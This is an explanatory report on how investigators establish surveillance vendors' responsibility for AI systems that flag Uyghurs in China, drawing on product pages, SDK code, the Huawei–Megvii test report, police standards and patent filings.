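# How investigators establish a vendor's responsibility for ethnic-targeting surveillance AI

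## What ethnic-targeting surveillance is and what investigators must prove

Ethnic-targeting surveillance is the use of monitoring technology to pick out people because they belong, or seem to belong, to a particular ethnic group. The best documented case is China, where police forces have sought camera systems that label passers-by as Uyghur or non-Uyghur. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim, Turkic-speaking people whose home region is Xinjiang, in the country's far northwest.

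It is often unclear which company did what in building these systems. A vendor makes or sells a surveillance product or part of one. An integrator combines products from several vendors into one system for a customer. The deployer, such as a police bureau, operates the finished system. When an alarm sounds and an officer stops a Uyghur man in the street, several organisations may have contributed, and each can blame the others.

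### Xinjiang since 2016

Kang (2025), in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, traced the crackdown in Xinjiang for the Associated Press (AP), a US news agency. The crackdown began in late 2016 and put around a million people in camps and prisons. The police were the main customer for the surveillance technology. They recruited nearly 100,000 officers, and workers wired more than 7,000 police outposts, often a few hundred metres apart. In August 2022, a United Nations report concluded that China's actions in Xinjiang "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity".

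The Chinese government rejects this account. It describes the camps as vocational training that helps fight extremism. In a December 2020 statement to CNBC, which appears in IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020), the Foreign Ministry wrote that the government's use of facial recognition was "not targeting any particular ethnic groups". The Xinjiang government told AP much the same in 2025.

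That is hard to reconcile with what Chinese police have asked suppliers for. In 2017 the Ministry of Public Security drafted a standard for face recognition in surveillance systems, which listed "Ethnicity recognition: (Uyghur/Non-Uyghur)" among its functions. The ministry never published the draft, so it isn't evidence of a binding national rule. But IPVM found 12 later government projects, from Gansu in the northwest to Beijing and the eastern coast, whose buyers required this kind of software.

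### Who investigates

IPVM, which found the draft, is a trade publication on video surveillance in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania. It tests cameras, takes no advertising or consulting fees from manufacturers, and has supplied documents for stories in several major US newspapers (McLaughlin, 2022, *The Tech Site That Took On China's Surveillance State*). Its founder openly takes ethical stands against the companies it covers, so it is not a neutral observer. Hikvision, a Chinese firm and the world's largest surveillance manufacturer, has asked US congressional ethics officials to investigate IPVM. But IPVM's reports usually reproduce the documents, so readers who distrust the publisher can still examine the evidence.

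AP's 2025 investigation drew on leaked emails and databases from a Chinese surveillance company, confidential government papers and interviews with more than 100 people. For *State of Surveillance* (2020), published by the Asia Society's digital magazine ChinaFile, Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg analysed some 76,000 government procurement notices and related documents from 2004 to May 2020. The latest study of Chinese surveillance by the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), a research organisation in Washington, uses more than 300,000 procurement records, according to Tatlow and Feng's *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (2026). Human Rights Watch has studied the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), the police data system in Xinjiang that combines information about residents and flags some of them to officers.

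These groups share material. ChinaFile gave AP many of its procurement records, and several newspaper stories rely on a document that IPVM found. Two reports that agree may therefore come from the same evidence.

Kondi (2026) found in the C4ADS study *Monitoring the Frontier* that police bureaus remain the main buyers of surveillance equipment in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and that Hikvision and its competitor Uniview remain major manufacturers of it despite US sanctions on both.

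### How a camera system targets an ethnic group

Face detection software first finds the part of a video frame that contains a face. An ethnicity classifier then assigns that face to an ethnic group. Vendors often list this function under "face attribute analysis", next to age, sex, glasses and beards.

To build an ethnicity classifier, engineers collect photographs, have people label each one by ethnicity, and adjust the software until its outputs match the labels. *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (Healy, 2021) estimated that a Uyghur classifier would need thousands of labelled Uyghur faces and probably thousands of hours of work. Healy, an IPVM researcher, wrote the expert report for the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London. Healy argues that ethnicity detection is a separate technology from face recognition, although vendors tend to market it as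 an extension, and that it takes a significant investment, so somebody has to decide to build it.

Ethnicity-recognition software normally outputs a confidence score. In a programming guide from the Chinese cloud company Kingsoft, the software returned 48.7% confidence that a sample face was Uyghur. Whoever configures the system sets a cut-off, so that face would count as Uyghur with a cut-off of 40% but not with one of 60%.

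A rule then determines what the system does with the result. A Uyghur alarm is a rule that alerts the operator whenever the classifier labels a face as Uyghur. Dahua, the second-largest surveillance manufacturer, built one into its city management software, which can automatically send the report to the police. Alibaba's cloud division instead offered Uyghur detection as part of a service that flags online images and videos for review or removal.

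In the last step, the system stores the image with its label, time and place, and officers can search it later even if there was no alarm. Reuters reviewed 50 Chinese tenders for software that sorts such images into files on individuals. In nine of them, the buyers wanted to identify Uyghur passers-by, connect the result to police early-warning systems and create archives of Uyghur faces (Taipei Times, 2022).

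How often such an alarm is right depends on the software's accuracy and on the share of passers-by who are Uyghur. Hikvision advertised at least 90% accuracy for a camera with this function, according to IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled*, while the ministry's 2017 draft required only 70%. Suppose that 100,000 people pass a camera in an eastern city, that 100 of them are Uyghur, and that the software labels 90% of each group correctly. It flags 90 Uyghurs and 9,990 other people, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is right. At 70% accuracy, about one in 430 is right. In a Xinjiang town where half the residents are Uyghur, the 90% software would be right nine times out of ten. A higher cut-off reduces false alarms but misses more Uyghurs. These errors don't help a vendor much, because a false alarm still draws police attention to someone for looking Uyghur.

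### Watchlists and risk scores

Face recognition in the strict sense compares a face with stored photographs and returns a probable identity. Police use it to match passers-by against a watchlist. ChinaFile found that police in Luchuan, a county in southern China, wanted a system that could hold five watchlists, each with its own type of alarm. A district of Hangzhou bought one with room for 999. Unlike a watchlist, a classifier can flag people whose photographs the police don't already have.

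Police can target an ethnic group without an ethnicity classifier, by filling a watchlist with its members or by reading ethnicity from an identity record. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* describes how Vera Zhou, a University of Washington student who could pass as a member of China's Han majority, set off an alarm at a shopping-mall checkpoint in 2019 when she scanned her identity card and looked into the camera. The card identified her as Hui, a Muslim minority. When she left her police precinct, she usually pretended to have forgotten the card and posed as a wealthy Han student, but she had not done so that day.

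Risk scoring is a third method, and it doesn't require cameras. Officials in Xinjiang rated residents, often on a 100-point scale, and deducted points for things like growing a beard or being Uyghur.

Whether a system uses a watchlist or an ethnicity classifier affects the vendor's responsibility. The vendor of an ethnicity classifier built the ethnic category into the product, whereas the ethnic element of a watchlist lies in the names that the police enter, which the vendor may never see.

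### The five links

To hold a vendor responsible, an investigator has to connect the vendor to what happened to people by showing capability, knowledge, supply, deployment and harm.

Capability means that the product can single out the group. Hikvision, for example, listed Uyghur and Han on its camera page among the ethnicities that the camera could distinguish.

Knowledge means that the vendor understood, or had every reason to understand, how customers would use the function. In a December 2019 document, Dahua described its software as giving police "Real-time Uyghur warnings", which leaves little doubt about who would receive the warnings and whom they would concern. Dahua denies the charge, writing on its US website, "We do not build systems that single out particular ethnicities." Vendors dispute knowledge more than any other element, usually with the general-purpose defence, which holds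 that the product has many uses and the customer alone chose the harmful one. Hikvision has long called itself a mere "product supplier", and Huawei answered in similar terms after IPVM found a report of a Uyghur alarm that Huawei had tested with the face-recognition company Megvii in 2018.

Supply means that the vendor's product went to a customer who would use it for ethnic targeting. IPVM obtained a December 2022 contract for 210 Hikvision cameras and Hikvision software, along with analytics to sort people into "unknown", "non-minority" or "Uyghur", according to Turkistan Times' *GPU giant says you can't stop secondary sales*. Hikvision had told a Danish newspaper in 2020 that it had removed its minority recognition function. The contract is good evidence of a sale, but it cannot show that anyone switched the function on.

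To prove deployment, investigators must show that somebody ran the function on real people. The New York Times reported in April 2019 that police in the central Chinese city of Sanmenxia had screened whether residents were Uyghurs 500,000 times in one month (passage reprinted by Best Practice AI). The China Project's *'Automated racism'* (2019) notes that the Times's sources included five people with direct knowledge of the systems and databases the police used.

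Harm means that people suffered as a result of the surveillance. In February 2018 the IJOP, which ran on software from the Chinese company Landasoft, flagged Parida Qabylqai, an ethnic Kazakh pharmacist, because she had visited her parents in Kazakhstan. She told AP that officers made her sign a confession, then cuffed and hooded her and took her to a camp.

These examples involve different companies and systems, so they cannot be combined into a case against any one company. The Qabylqai case involved travel data and no ethnicity classifier. A case against a vendor needs all the links to concern the same product, and usually at least one is missing. The Los Angeles Times (2021), which published Dahua's police guide, could not establish whether anyone had put the warning into use. In IPVM's 12 projects, the buyers plainly wanted Uyghur detection, but the paperwork left the supplier unclear.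 ChinaFile also cautions that what officials propose, and even what they buy, is an unreliable guide to what they install and how well they use it.

A software development kit (SDK) is the code and manuals that a vendor gives to programmers who build on its product. An interoperability test checks whether one firm's software runs on another firm's equipment. In public buying, the tender is the buyer's request, the award is the choice of supplier, and acceptance is the buyer's confirmation of delivery. The table is a rough guide to what each type of evidence supports, and a single unusually explicit document can support more than its row suggests.

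| Evidence | Capability | Knowledge | Supply | Deployment | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages and manuals | usually | usually | – | – | – |
| Software code, including SDKs | usually | sometimes | – | – | – |
| Interoperability test reports | usually | usually | – | – | – |
| Patents and research papers | sometimes | sometimes | – | – | – |
| Tenders | – | sometimes | – | – | – |
| Awards and acceptance records | sometimes | sometimes | usually | sometimes | – |
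| Leaked company and police files | sometimes | usually | usually | usually | sometimes |
| Analysis of software in police use | usually | sometimes | sometimes | usually | – |
| Field photographs | – | – | sometimes | sometimes | – |
| Testimony | – | sometimes | – | usually | usually |

### Ethnicity classifiers outside China

Firms outside China also sell this technology. *Race Recognition*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, lists firms that offer race classification to shops, billboard companies and dating apps. In 2021, IPVM's *Russian Face Rec Suppliers Offer Ethnicity Analytics, Raising Alarm* reported that AxxonSoft, NtechLab, Tevian and VisionLabs, all suppliers to the Russian government, offered ethnicity analytics. Russian police have a record of ethnic profiling, so concern about the function was reasonable, but neither IPVM nor Reuters could confirm that any Russian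 authority used it.

The companies had other explanations for the function. NtechLab and VisionLabs said it helped them check whether face recognition worked equally well across ethnic groups, and VisionLabs added that it had never sold a licence for it. AxxonSoft said the function had come in "inadvertently" with other firms' software, and removed it. Tevian described it as mostly a "check mark" on a feature list and admitted that it did not know which of its partners used it. The companies have an interest in being believed, and nobody has independently confirmed what they said. Still, their explanations are plausible enough that the capability alone cannot show an intent to persecute.

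A classifier's categories affect how many innocent uses it has. VisionLabs sorted faces into Asian, Black, Indian and White, and AxxonSoft maintained that the software it used could not tell Central Asian migrants from local citizens. A classifier that sorts faces only into Uyghur and non-Uyghur has far fewer innocent uses. A vendor could still argue that it built the label to test its own face recognition for bias, but that argument is much weaker if the same label appears in a manual for police.

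## Product pages, software code and test reports

Vendors describe their products in sales pages, in code and manuals for programmers, and in reports on tests with business partners. These documents are useful to investigators because the company wrote them itself, usually before anyone had accused it of wrongdoing. But the company can also delete them from its website within hours. Several of the best-known cases began when IPVM or an independent programmer found such a document on a public site.

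### Hikvision's camera page

In November 2019, IPVM found a page for a camera on Hikvision's Chinese website. According to the page, the camera could tell men from women, recognise glasses, masks, caps and beards, and determine skin colour and "ethnicity (such as Uyghurs, Han)". Hikvision claimed at least 90% accuracy for all of these.

IPVM later printed the Chinese sentence beside its translation, so readers of Chinese can check it. The translation is sound. The original also contains the words "such as", which leave open whether the camera could recognise other groups. IPVM wrote that the software sorted people into only these two, a slightly stronger claim than Hikvision's sentence supports.

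Google's search results showed that Hikvision's page was first indexed in April 2019, and the page listed the same date for its last update. IPVM used these dates to establish that the page had been online for about seven months. The two dates may not be fully independent, since Google sometimes takes the date it displays from the page itself, but Hikvision had no obvious reason to backdate its own advertisement.

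Hikvision updated an advertisement for Uyghur recognition in April 2019. This fits badly with a New York Times report of 14 April 2019, based on an unnamed person's account, that the company began phasing out its minority recognition function in 2018. IPVM had seen that function in May 2018, when Hikvision inadvertently displayed it at a conference in China. It labelled people as "ethnic minority" without naming a group. Also in April 2019, Hikvision disclosed that it had commissioned an internal review of its human rights record in Xinjiang, so its managers knew that the subject was sensitive. The advertisement was still online in October, when the US government put Hikvision on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of organisations to which exports need a licence.

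IPVM asked Hikvision about the page on a Friday in early November. Hikvision soon deleted it, declined to comment and did not answer when IPVM asked why. The deletion is limited evidence, because a company would also take down a page it had found to be wrong, but Hikvision did not call the page a mistake.

In 2020 Hikvision gave the Danish newspaper Politiken a different explanation. It wrote that the recognition function "was not focused on any single ethnic group" and that a firmware update (a new version of the software inside the camera) had removed it. This is good evidence that the function had existed, but weak evidence that it was gone, because Hikvision gave Politiken no proof and a firmware update only changes cameras whose owners install it. IPVM also pointed out that the statement might refer only to the older "ethnic minority" label, and Hikvision refused to clarify. Hikvision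 cited the New York Times story of 14 April 2019 as earlier coverage of the removal, which would mean the function was removed no later than the month when the company last updated the page. A careless web team could explain that, but later reporting, such as The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips*, contradicts the claim of removal more directly.

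### What 90% accuracy would mean

Hikvision did not explain what the 90% measured. It most naturally means that the software is correct for nine in ten Uyghurs and nine in ten other people, as in the earlier example. If 1,000 of a city's 100,000 passers-by are Uyghur, ten times as many as in that example, the software would flag 900 Uyghurs and 9,900 of the 99,000 others, so about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

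If p is the Uyghur share of passers-by, s the share of Uyghurs whom the software flags, and f the share of other people whom it flags, then the share of alarms that are correct is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). When p is small, f matters far more than s. For half of its alarms to be correct in the city with 1,000 Uyghurs, software that flags 900 of them could mislabel only 900 of the 99,000 other people, an error rate of 0.9%.

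The 90% could also mean the share of all faces that the software labels correctly. A buyer would then learn almost nothing from it, because in the same city, software that never labelled anybody as Uyghur would be correct for 99% of faces. A useful specification would give separate error rates for Uyghurs and for everyone else, but Hikvision gave one figure for beards, hats and ethnicity together.

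Real cameras probably perform worse than the specification. John Honovich, IPVM's president, told CNBC that IPVM doubted the accuracy of ethnicity recognition even in perfect conditions, and that bad angles, bad light and long distances would reduce it further. The interview appears in The Standard's *Huawei and Megvii tested software to alert police to Uighurs report says*.

Even software this unreliable directs police towards Uyghurs, which weakens any argument by a vendor that it could not have done much harm. If officers in the example city stopped people at random, one in a hundred would be Uyghur. If they followed the alarms, it would be about one in twelve. The 900 correct alarms concern people who have done nothing except be Uyghur. More accurate software would wrongly flag fewer Han passers-by but would not help the Uyghurs. The error rate matters for counting who suffered, but a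 vendor who offers police an alarm for Uyghurs has the same purpose whether or not the alarm works well.

### Labels in software development kits

Cameras often send their results as numbers, and the vendor's SDK contains lists that define each number. One line in Dahua's SDK was EM_NATION_TYPE_UYGUR = 1. A programmer who received a 1 in that field would know the equipment had classified the face as Uyghur, and could write a rule that set off an alarm. The list is separate from the classifier, so it shows that Dahua's data format included a Uyghur label but not whether any camera ever assigned it.

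Serge Bazanski, a software security engineer, found the line in November 2020 in a copy of the code on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. The South China Morning Post reported that Uyghurs were the only ethnic group that the code listed by name. Dahua told the newspaper that it "does not sell products that feature [an] ethnicity-focused recognition function". This denial covers only sales, and a company can develop a function without selling it.

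Three months later, the police guides that IPVM gave to the Los Angeles Times partly filled the gap. According to one guide, the real-time Uyghur warning required equipment that could "support reporting Uighur attributes". Some Dahua equipment probably had this ability, since there would otherwise have been little reason to specify it. The guide also described a separate warning for "non-local Uighurs". A face doesn't show where someone lives, so the software presumably combined the classifier's label with other information, such as a register of residents. Another Dahua document, from March 2020, offered police a category of "Uyghurs with hidden terrorist inclinations". Healy could not find out how Dahua or the police decided who belonged in it, but elsewhere a full beard or visits to a mosque had been enough to bring someone under suspicion.

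Dahua's code also had a list for race, with numbers for yellow, black and white. Daniel Lewkovitz, who runs an Australian security company, found a race filter in Dahua's SmartPSS program on a desktop computer while reviewing footage for a police case. The filter covered race, not Uyghur ethnicity, so it doesn't prove that the Uyghur label also reached customers, but it does show that Dahua turned a demographic category into a working menu option and shipped it to a customer abroad.

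According to IPVM's *Tiandy PRC China Surveillance Giant*, the July 2020 version of the SDK from Tiandy, a large manufacturer in Tianjin, contained a "race" field with the values yellow, black, white and "the Uygurs". Another function rated each face from 0 to 100 and counted anyone above 50 as a member of an ethnic minority. This score is stronger evidence than a label alone, because someone at Tiandy had to decide what the scale meant and where to put the cut-off. Tiandy also advertised ethnicity analysis for several cameras. For one of them it warned that "age and ethnicity statistics are imprecise", which reads more like a technical caution than a sales claim.

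IPVM's *Uniview PRC China Investigation* found that Uniview's software development kit had a field for ethnic code, misspelled "ethic", that listed only Uyghurs, although China officially recognises 56 ethnic groups. Bresee, a face-recognition firm with the same parent company, published an explainer in which "ethnicity" covered Uyghurs, Tibetans and Han.

Alibaba's documents help investigators interpret the vaguer wording that other vendors use. Healy told the Uyghur Tribunal that a programming guide for Alibaba's cloud service offered to detect "Whether [the face] is a minority (Uyghur)". Two other Alibaba guides offered to detect whether a face belonged to an ethnic minority, without mentioning Uyghurs. Given the first guide, "minority" in the other two probably meant Uyghurs as well. Reading the same meaning into another firm's documents would be riskier, since Bresee's category also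 covered Tibetans.

### Standards that vendors helped to write

Chinese police often buy surveillance equipment according to technical standards that vendors help to write. The 2017 draft that named the Uyghurs remained unpublished, but in March 2021 IPVM reported on several published standards with fields for ethnicity or skin colour, and on the companies that helped draft them. Biometric Update's *China’s controversial face biometrics standards co-authored by Dahua, Hikvision, Yitu* summarised the findings. Uniview, Dahua and Hikvision co-wrote GA/T 1400.3-2017, a Ministry of Public Security standard for surveillance systems. Yitu, a face-recognition company, co-wrote GA/T 1756-2020, which sorts skin colour into white, black, yellow, brown and other.

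GA/T 1400.3 requires systems to record ethnicity but does not specify which groups to recognise. Healy takes "ethnicity" in these standards as shorthand for "Uyghur", because the unpublished draft and several police tenders used it that way. That is a reasonable inference about what buyers wanted, but a vendor could fill in an ethnicity field without singling out Uyghurs.

Officially, the standards only recommend the ethnicity functions. A supplier of the standards told IPVM that companies should treat "recommended" as mandatory, and buyers sometimes required the functions. Asher-Schapiro reports in *China found using surveillance firms to help write ethnic-tracking specs* that in November 2020, a small housing project in Beijing required its camera supplier to meet a standard that allowed sorting by skin tone, ethnicity and hairstyle.

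Dahua called it "false" that it had helped to draft standards for detecting ethnic groups, and said it "was not involved in creating the database section" that mentions them. Biometric Update shortened this to a denial that Dahua had helped to create the standard, but Dahua's statement concerns only that section and does not rule out work on the rest. The denial could well be true, since Chinese standards normally name the drafting organisations for the whole document, not for each section. Co-authorship alone therefore cannot show that Dahua proposed the ethnicity field. It is much better evidence that Dahua knew what police expected its equipment to record.

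The standards are weak evidence of daily practice. Greg Walton of the Canadian think tank SecDev, who studies live police databases, told Asher-Schapiro that many already have fields such as race and skin colour, but that these are not always filled in. He sees the standards as a sign of what the government hopes to collect.

Researchers have made mistakes about Chinese technical standards. IPVM first reported that Uniview had co-written six of the police standards and later corrected the number to two. Healy's report describes DB4403/T 43-2020, which calls for a confidence score from 0 to 100 for membership of an ethnic group, as a Xinjiang standard, but the prefix DB4403 denotes Shenzhen, a city on the south coast thousands of kilometres from Xinjiang. A prosecutor who repeated that error would misstate where the requirement applied and give the defence an easy objection.

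### The Huawei–Megvii test report

A product page records only what one company claims. An interoperability test report is often better evidence, because two companies took part and one checked the other's work. The best-known example involves Huawei and Megvii, one of China's largest face-recognition firms. Huawei had marked the report "confidential", but IPVM found it on the company's European website through a Google search. IPVM and the Washington Post published their findings on 8 December 2020.

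The "Huawei Video Cloud Solution and Megvii Dynamic Face Recognition Interoperability Test Report" (translated title) is dated 8 January 2018, before most of the international attention to Uyghur recognition. The title names both companies, so neither can easily claim the project was the other's.

In the summary, Huawei's testers wrote that their company and Megvii had "jointly provided a face recognition solution". Huawei contributed cameras, servers, storage, network equipment and its FusionSphere cloud platform, and Megvii contributed the face-recognition software. The processing ran on Nvidia chips, which the testers praised.

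Huawei listed dozens of "basic functions" of Megvii's software that it had verified, including "Uyghur alert", which it marked "passed". In a separate box, Huawei recorded that the software had also passed at determining ethnicity as part of "face attribute analysis". Biometric Update's *Huawei accused of using ethnicity-based biometrics to develop alert for Chinese authorities* adds that an operator could call up the ten seconds of video before and after the software identified a Uyghur. Honovich told CNBC that Megvii's software would generate the alarm and send it to Huawei's system, where police or other operators could review it and respond.

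In an interoperability test, "passed" may mean only that the alarm reached Huawei's platform when it should have, so the result doesn't show that the software recognised Uyghurs accurately. It does show that the alarm existed, and Huawei's description of it as a basic function suggests that it was an ordinary part of Megvii's software and not an extra for one customer. The report is strong evidence of Megvii's capability and stronger evidence of Huawei's knowledge, since Huawei's own staff checked the alarm and wrote down the result.

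Neither company disputed that the document was genuine. Huawei deleted it after the inquiries and replied that it was "simply a test" which had "not seen real-world application". It also said that it supplied only general-purpose products and no custom algorithms. That is consistent with the report, because the algorithm was Megvii's. The claim that nobody had used the system is harder to accept. IPVM asked how Huawei could be certain, and Huawei declined to answer CNBC's further questions. A company that lets customers decide how to use its products is also in a poor position to guarantee that none of them used this system.

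Companies usually run such tests because they want to sell their products together. Huawei's online marketplace offered a Megvii face-recognition product, with a note that the two firms had completed interoperability testing. IPVM could not establish whether that was the same test.

Megvii replied that its products were "not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups", and would not discuss the document on the record. It is hard to see how an alert that names an ethnic group would not label that group. In a fax to CNBC, the Chinese Foreign Ministry called the report "purely slander" and denied any ethnic targeting. It did not address the text of the document, which both companies had already acknowledged.

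Huawei's position shifted over the next two months. It told the BBC that the language in the report was "completely unacceptable" and that its technologies were not designed to identify ethnic groups, but that language described a function Huawei had tested. Then, on 31 January 2021, Kenneth Fredriksen, its executive vice president for the Nordic region, confirmed to Politiken that Huawei had tested and patented ethnicity-detection systems. The Washington Post's *Huawei official speaks out on why he resigned* (2021) also reported that Fredriksen said this work had stopped. He denied any intention to discriminate and blamed a lack of internal controls over such projects. His admission of the tests and patents is stronger evidence than the earlier denials because it went against the company's interest.

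Huawei's other marketing also weakened its general-purpose defence. *Huawei worked on several surveillance systems promoted to identify ethnicity, documents show* (Dou and Harwell, 2020) reported that the company had developed surveillance products with dozens of security contractors, and that some of these were marketed as able to identify a person's ethnicity. The BBC's *Huawei*, an article on a resignation at the company, reported that four partners besides Megvii had such products. A year later the Washington Post reviewed more than 100 Huawei presentations. Stars and Stripes' *Documents link Huawei to China surveillance programs* (2021) reprinted the results, which included pitches for tools to identify people by voice, monitor "political individuals of interest" and manage the re-education and labour schedules of prisoners. The presentations show Huawei's own sales staff promoting specific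 uses, but not that Huawei developed the ethnicity software itself.

Most of the consequences were reputational. The French footballer Antoine Griezmann ended a sponsorship deal with Huawei within days. Tommy Zwicky, the vice president of communications at Huawei's Danish office, resigned and later told the Washington Post that he had been told internally, "We will not admit we made a mistake". Politicians in several countries condemned the company, and the US State Department cited the media reports in its annual human rights report. Megvii had been on the Entity List since October 2019 for its role in Xinjiang. Huawei was already under US sanctions, but as of December 2020 none of them concerned the Uyghurs.

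### How investigators preserve the pages

Hikvision, Dahua, Uniview, Tiandy and Huawei all deleted material after somebody drew attention to it, so investigators have to save a document before asking the vendor about it. IPVM saved copies of Tiandy's documents before sending the company questions. Tiandy never replied, but the links to the documents stopped working soon afterwards.

Screenshots are the quickest way to save a web page and the easiest to fake, since anyone can edit the page's text in a browser before capturing it. They also get separated from their source as they spread. After the Hikvision story, a reporter at the technology site The Verge tweeted an illustration as a Hikvision marketing image, although IPVM had made it and labelled it as its own. The tweet got more than 1,000 retweets. IPVM withdrew the illustration and sent corrections, but anyone who saw only the tweet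 had reason to distrust the real evidence once they learned that the picture was not Hikvision's.

A public archive is safer than an investigator's own copy because the reader need not trust the investigator. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores its own copy of a page with the time of capture, and it holds a copy of the Dahua code on GitHub from 2 November 2020. The Los Angeles Times attributed the GitHub copy to Dahua, but Santilli (2020), in *EM_NATION_TYPE_UYGUR*, thought it was probably unofficial. If it was, someone outside Dahua could in principle have added the Uyghur line, and even a perfect archive of the GitHub page would not show whether Dahua wrote it.

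Santilli, a programmer and a fierce opponent of the Chinese Communist Party, dealt with this by downloading the SDK from Dahua's website and finding the same line there. Santilli then published the file's name and hash. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. Anyone who downloaded the same SDK from Dahua before the deletion can calculate its hash and compare the two. If they match, Santilli did not alter the file, and Santilli's political views are irrelevant.

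An investigator cannot tell from the hash where the file came from. Establishing that requires the download address, the time and preferably a second person who downloaded the file separately. Santilli also recorded that Dahua sent GitHub a copyright complaint on 20 November 2020 about a repository in Santilli's account. If the repository contained the SDK, the complaint helps to authenticate the SDK, because Dahua could claim copyright only in code it owned.

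Investigators should keep the Chinese original as well as the translation. IPVM reported that Uniview had supplied 300 facial recognition cameras to police in Tibet's "Kunlun County", which does not exist. Kunlun was the name of the identification system, and the police who had bought it were in Hunan, in central China. IPVM could correct the mistake because Uniview's post was still available.

### Exaggeration, copied labels and missing installations

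A product page is an advertisement, and a firm that wants police contracts may list functions that barely work. Hikvision's 90% figure is supported only by the company's own claim. In an open letter to Dahua's employees, IPVM argued that a manufacturer that specifies a function in its public documentation intends to deliver it, "whether it works well or not". By IPVM's count, Dahua had specified ethnic or racial tracking three times, for cameras, servers and its SDK. Three such specifications are unlikely to be a mistake, but they don't prove that the function worked well.

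Exaggeration is also less plausible in technical documents than in advertisements. Programmers who use an SDK would soon notice if a promised field always came back empty, and Huawei's testers had little to gain by inventing a result in a confidential report. Even a false claim is still evidence of what a vendor knew, since a company that invents a Uyghur alarm to impress the police must believe that the police want one.

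A more serious objection is that programmers copy lists of labels from standards, partners and other firms' software, so a company might publish a Uyghur label that nobody there had chosen. AxxonSoft gave this kind of explanation for its own ethnicity function, and it may have been true. An investigator can test the explanation by looking at the rest of the list. China's national code for ethnic groups, which official records use, covers all 56 groups and gives Han the number 1 and Uyghurs the number 5. If Dahua had simply copied the national code, its SDK would contain 56 names, but its list named only Uyghurs and gave them the number 1. Tiandy's list puts Uyghurs next to three skin colours, which no ordinary classification would do, so somebody seems to have added them on purpose.

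Dahua or Tiandy could still have copied a short list from a customer or another vendor. According to Healy, Dahua's SDK contained the phrase "Ethnicity Recognition: (Uyghur/Non-Uyghur)", which nearly matches the wording of the ministry's unpublished 2017 draft. If that quotation is exact, both probably came from the same source. This would weaken the case that Dahua came up with the category, but strengthen the case that it knew who wanted it. Investigators can also look for shared numbering or spelling mistakes. If Uniview's "ethic" code turned up in another company's software, it would suggest that one had copied from the other.

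None of these documents shows that a particular police force installed the function. Huawei's testers did not mention a customer or a place, and the experts Asher-Schapiro consulted were unsure how far any ethnic recognition system in China was operational. The documents can still help investigators search for installations, because a product page normally includes a model number and an SDK has a version number. An investigator who finds the same model in a police purchase list can link the purchase to the product page, if somebody saved the page before the vendor deleted it.

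## Patents and research papers

A vendor cannot delete a published patent application the way it can delete a product page. The patent office records who applied and when, and the text stays public even if the applicant later abandons the application. This gives investigators an official date by which the company had put the idea in writing. The evidence is limited because a company can apply for a patent on something it never builds.

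### How to read a patent

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, normally for 20 years from the filing date. In return, the owner has to explain publicly how the invention works. The front page lists the applicant, the inventors and the main dates. For example, *Pedestrian attribute identification and positioning method and convolutional neural network system* (Feng, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes software that recognises a pedestrian's attributes and locates each one in the picture. Huawei and the Institute of Automation, part of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, jointly filed the US application on 4 March 2020. The US patent office published it that August and granted the patent in February 2023. Both organisations own the patent, so neither could easily present the method as somebody else's work.

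The filing date on the front page of a patent document may not be the earliest one. On 20 September 2019, Huawei filed a US application by Yao, Feng and Li on recognising the appearance of a person or thing in an image. It followed an international application of 20 March 2017, so an investigator who used the US date would place the work two and a half years too late. The earliest date can also be too early for a particular phrase, because applicants sometimes add text when they file again, and a phrase dates only from the first version that contains it.

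Chinese patent applications normally stay secret for 18 months after the first filing, unless the applicant asks for earlier publication. A search therefore misses most of what companies have filed in the past 18 months.

News reports tend to call even an application a "patent", but an application is only a request, which the examiner may refuse or the applicant may withdraw. In China, the publication number ends in A for an application and B for a granted patent. An application that describes recognising Uyghurs shows that the company has thought about it, even if the examiner later refuses the application. A grant also shows that the examiner considered the method new, but not that it works well or that anybody uses it.

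The body of a patent document consists mainly of a description and claims. The description explains the invention, usually with many examples. The claims are a numbered list that defines what others may not do without the owner's permission. Suppose a company has found a better way to recognise pedestrians' attributes. Its first claim would probably cover any attribute. A narrower claim could specify that the attribute is ethnicity, or that the system sounds an alarm when the person is Uyghur. Or the company could mention ethnicity only in the description, by writing that attributes may include age, sex, hats and "ethnicity (Han, Uyghur)".

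A patent claim to a Uyghur alarm would be serious evidence, because a company would have little reason to seek the exclusive right to that use unless it expected somebody to want the alarm. An example in the description is weaker evidence. Patent lawyers add examples freely, because a broad description helps to justify broad claims, and they label them as examples. *Pedestrian attribute identification method and system, computer equipment and storage medium*, a Chinese filing copied in Patsnap's patent database, introduces the detailed part of its description as "exemplary embodiments".

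Courts read a patent's claims in light of its description, so a Uyghur example in the description helps to show that a claim to "attributes" covers Uyghur recognition. The company could then own the method as applied to Uyghurs even if its claims never use the word.

### The filings that IPVM found

In January 2021, IPVM reported on a group of patent filings in which Chinese companies mentioned ethnicity recognition. Asher-Schapiro's *Chinese tech patents tools that can detect, track Uighurs* dates some of them to as early as 2017. IPVM shared its findings with the BBC, whose article *Huawei patent mentions use of Uighur-spotting tech* contains the fullest account of the documents and the companies' replies.

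Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences filed a patent application in July 2018, six months after Huawei tested Megvii's Uyghur alarm. The inventors wanted to recognise pedestrians' features more accurately as people sit, stand or otherwise change posture. They listed "race (Han, Uighur)" among the attributes that the software could recognise, although the invention would work in the same way without the ethnic label.

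The July 2019 filing by SenseTime, another of China's large face-recognition companies, is more directly about finding people. It describes ways to search images more efficiently for "security protection". Its sample searches include "a middle-aged Uighur with sunglasses and a beard" and a Uyghur wearing a mask. Whoever wrote these examples imagined an operator, probably a police officer or a guard, looking for a Uyghur.

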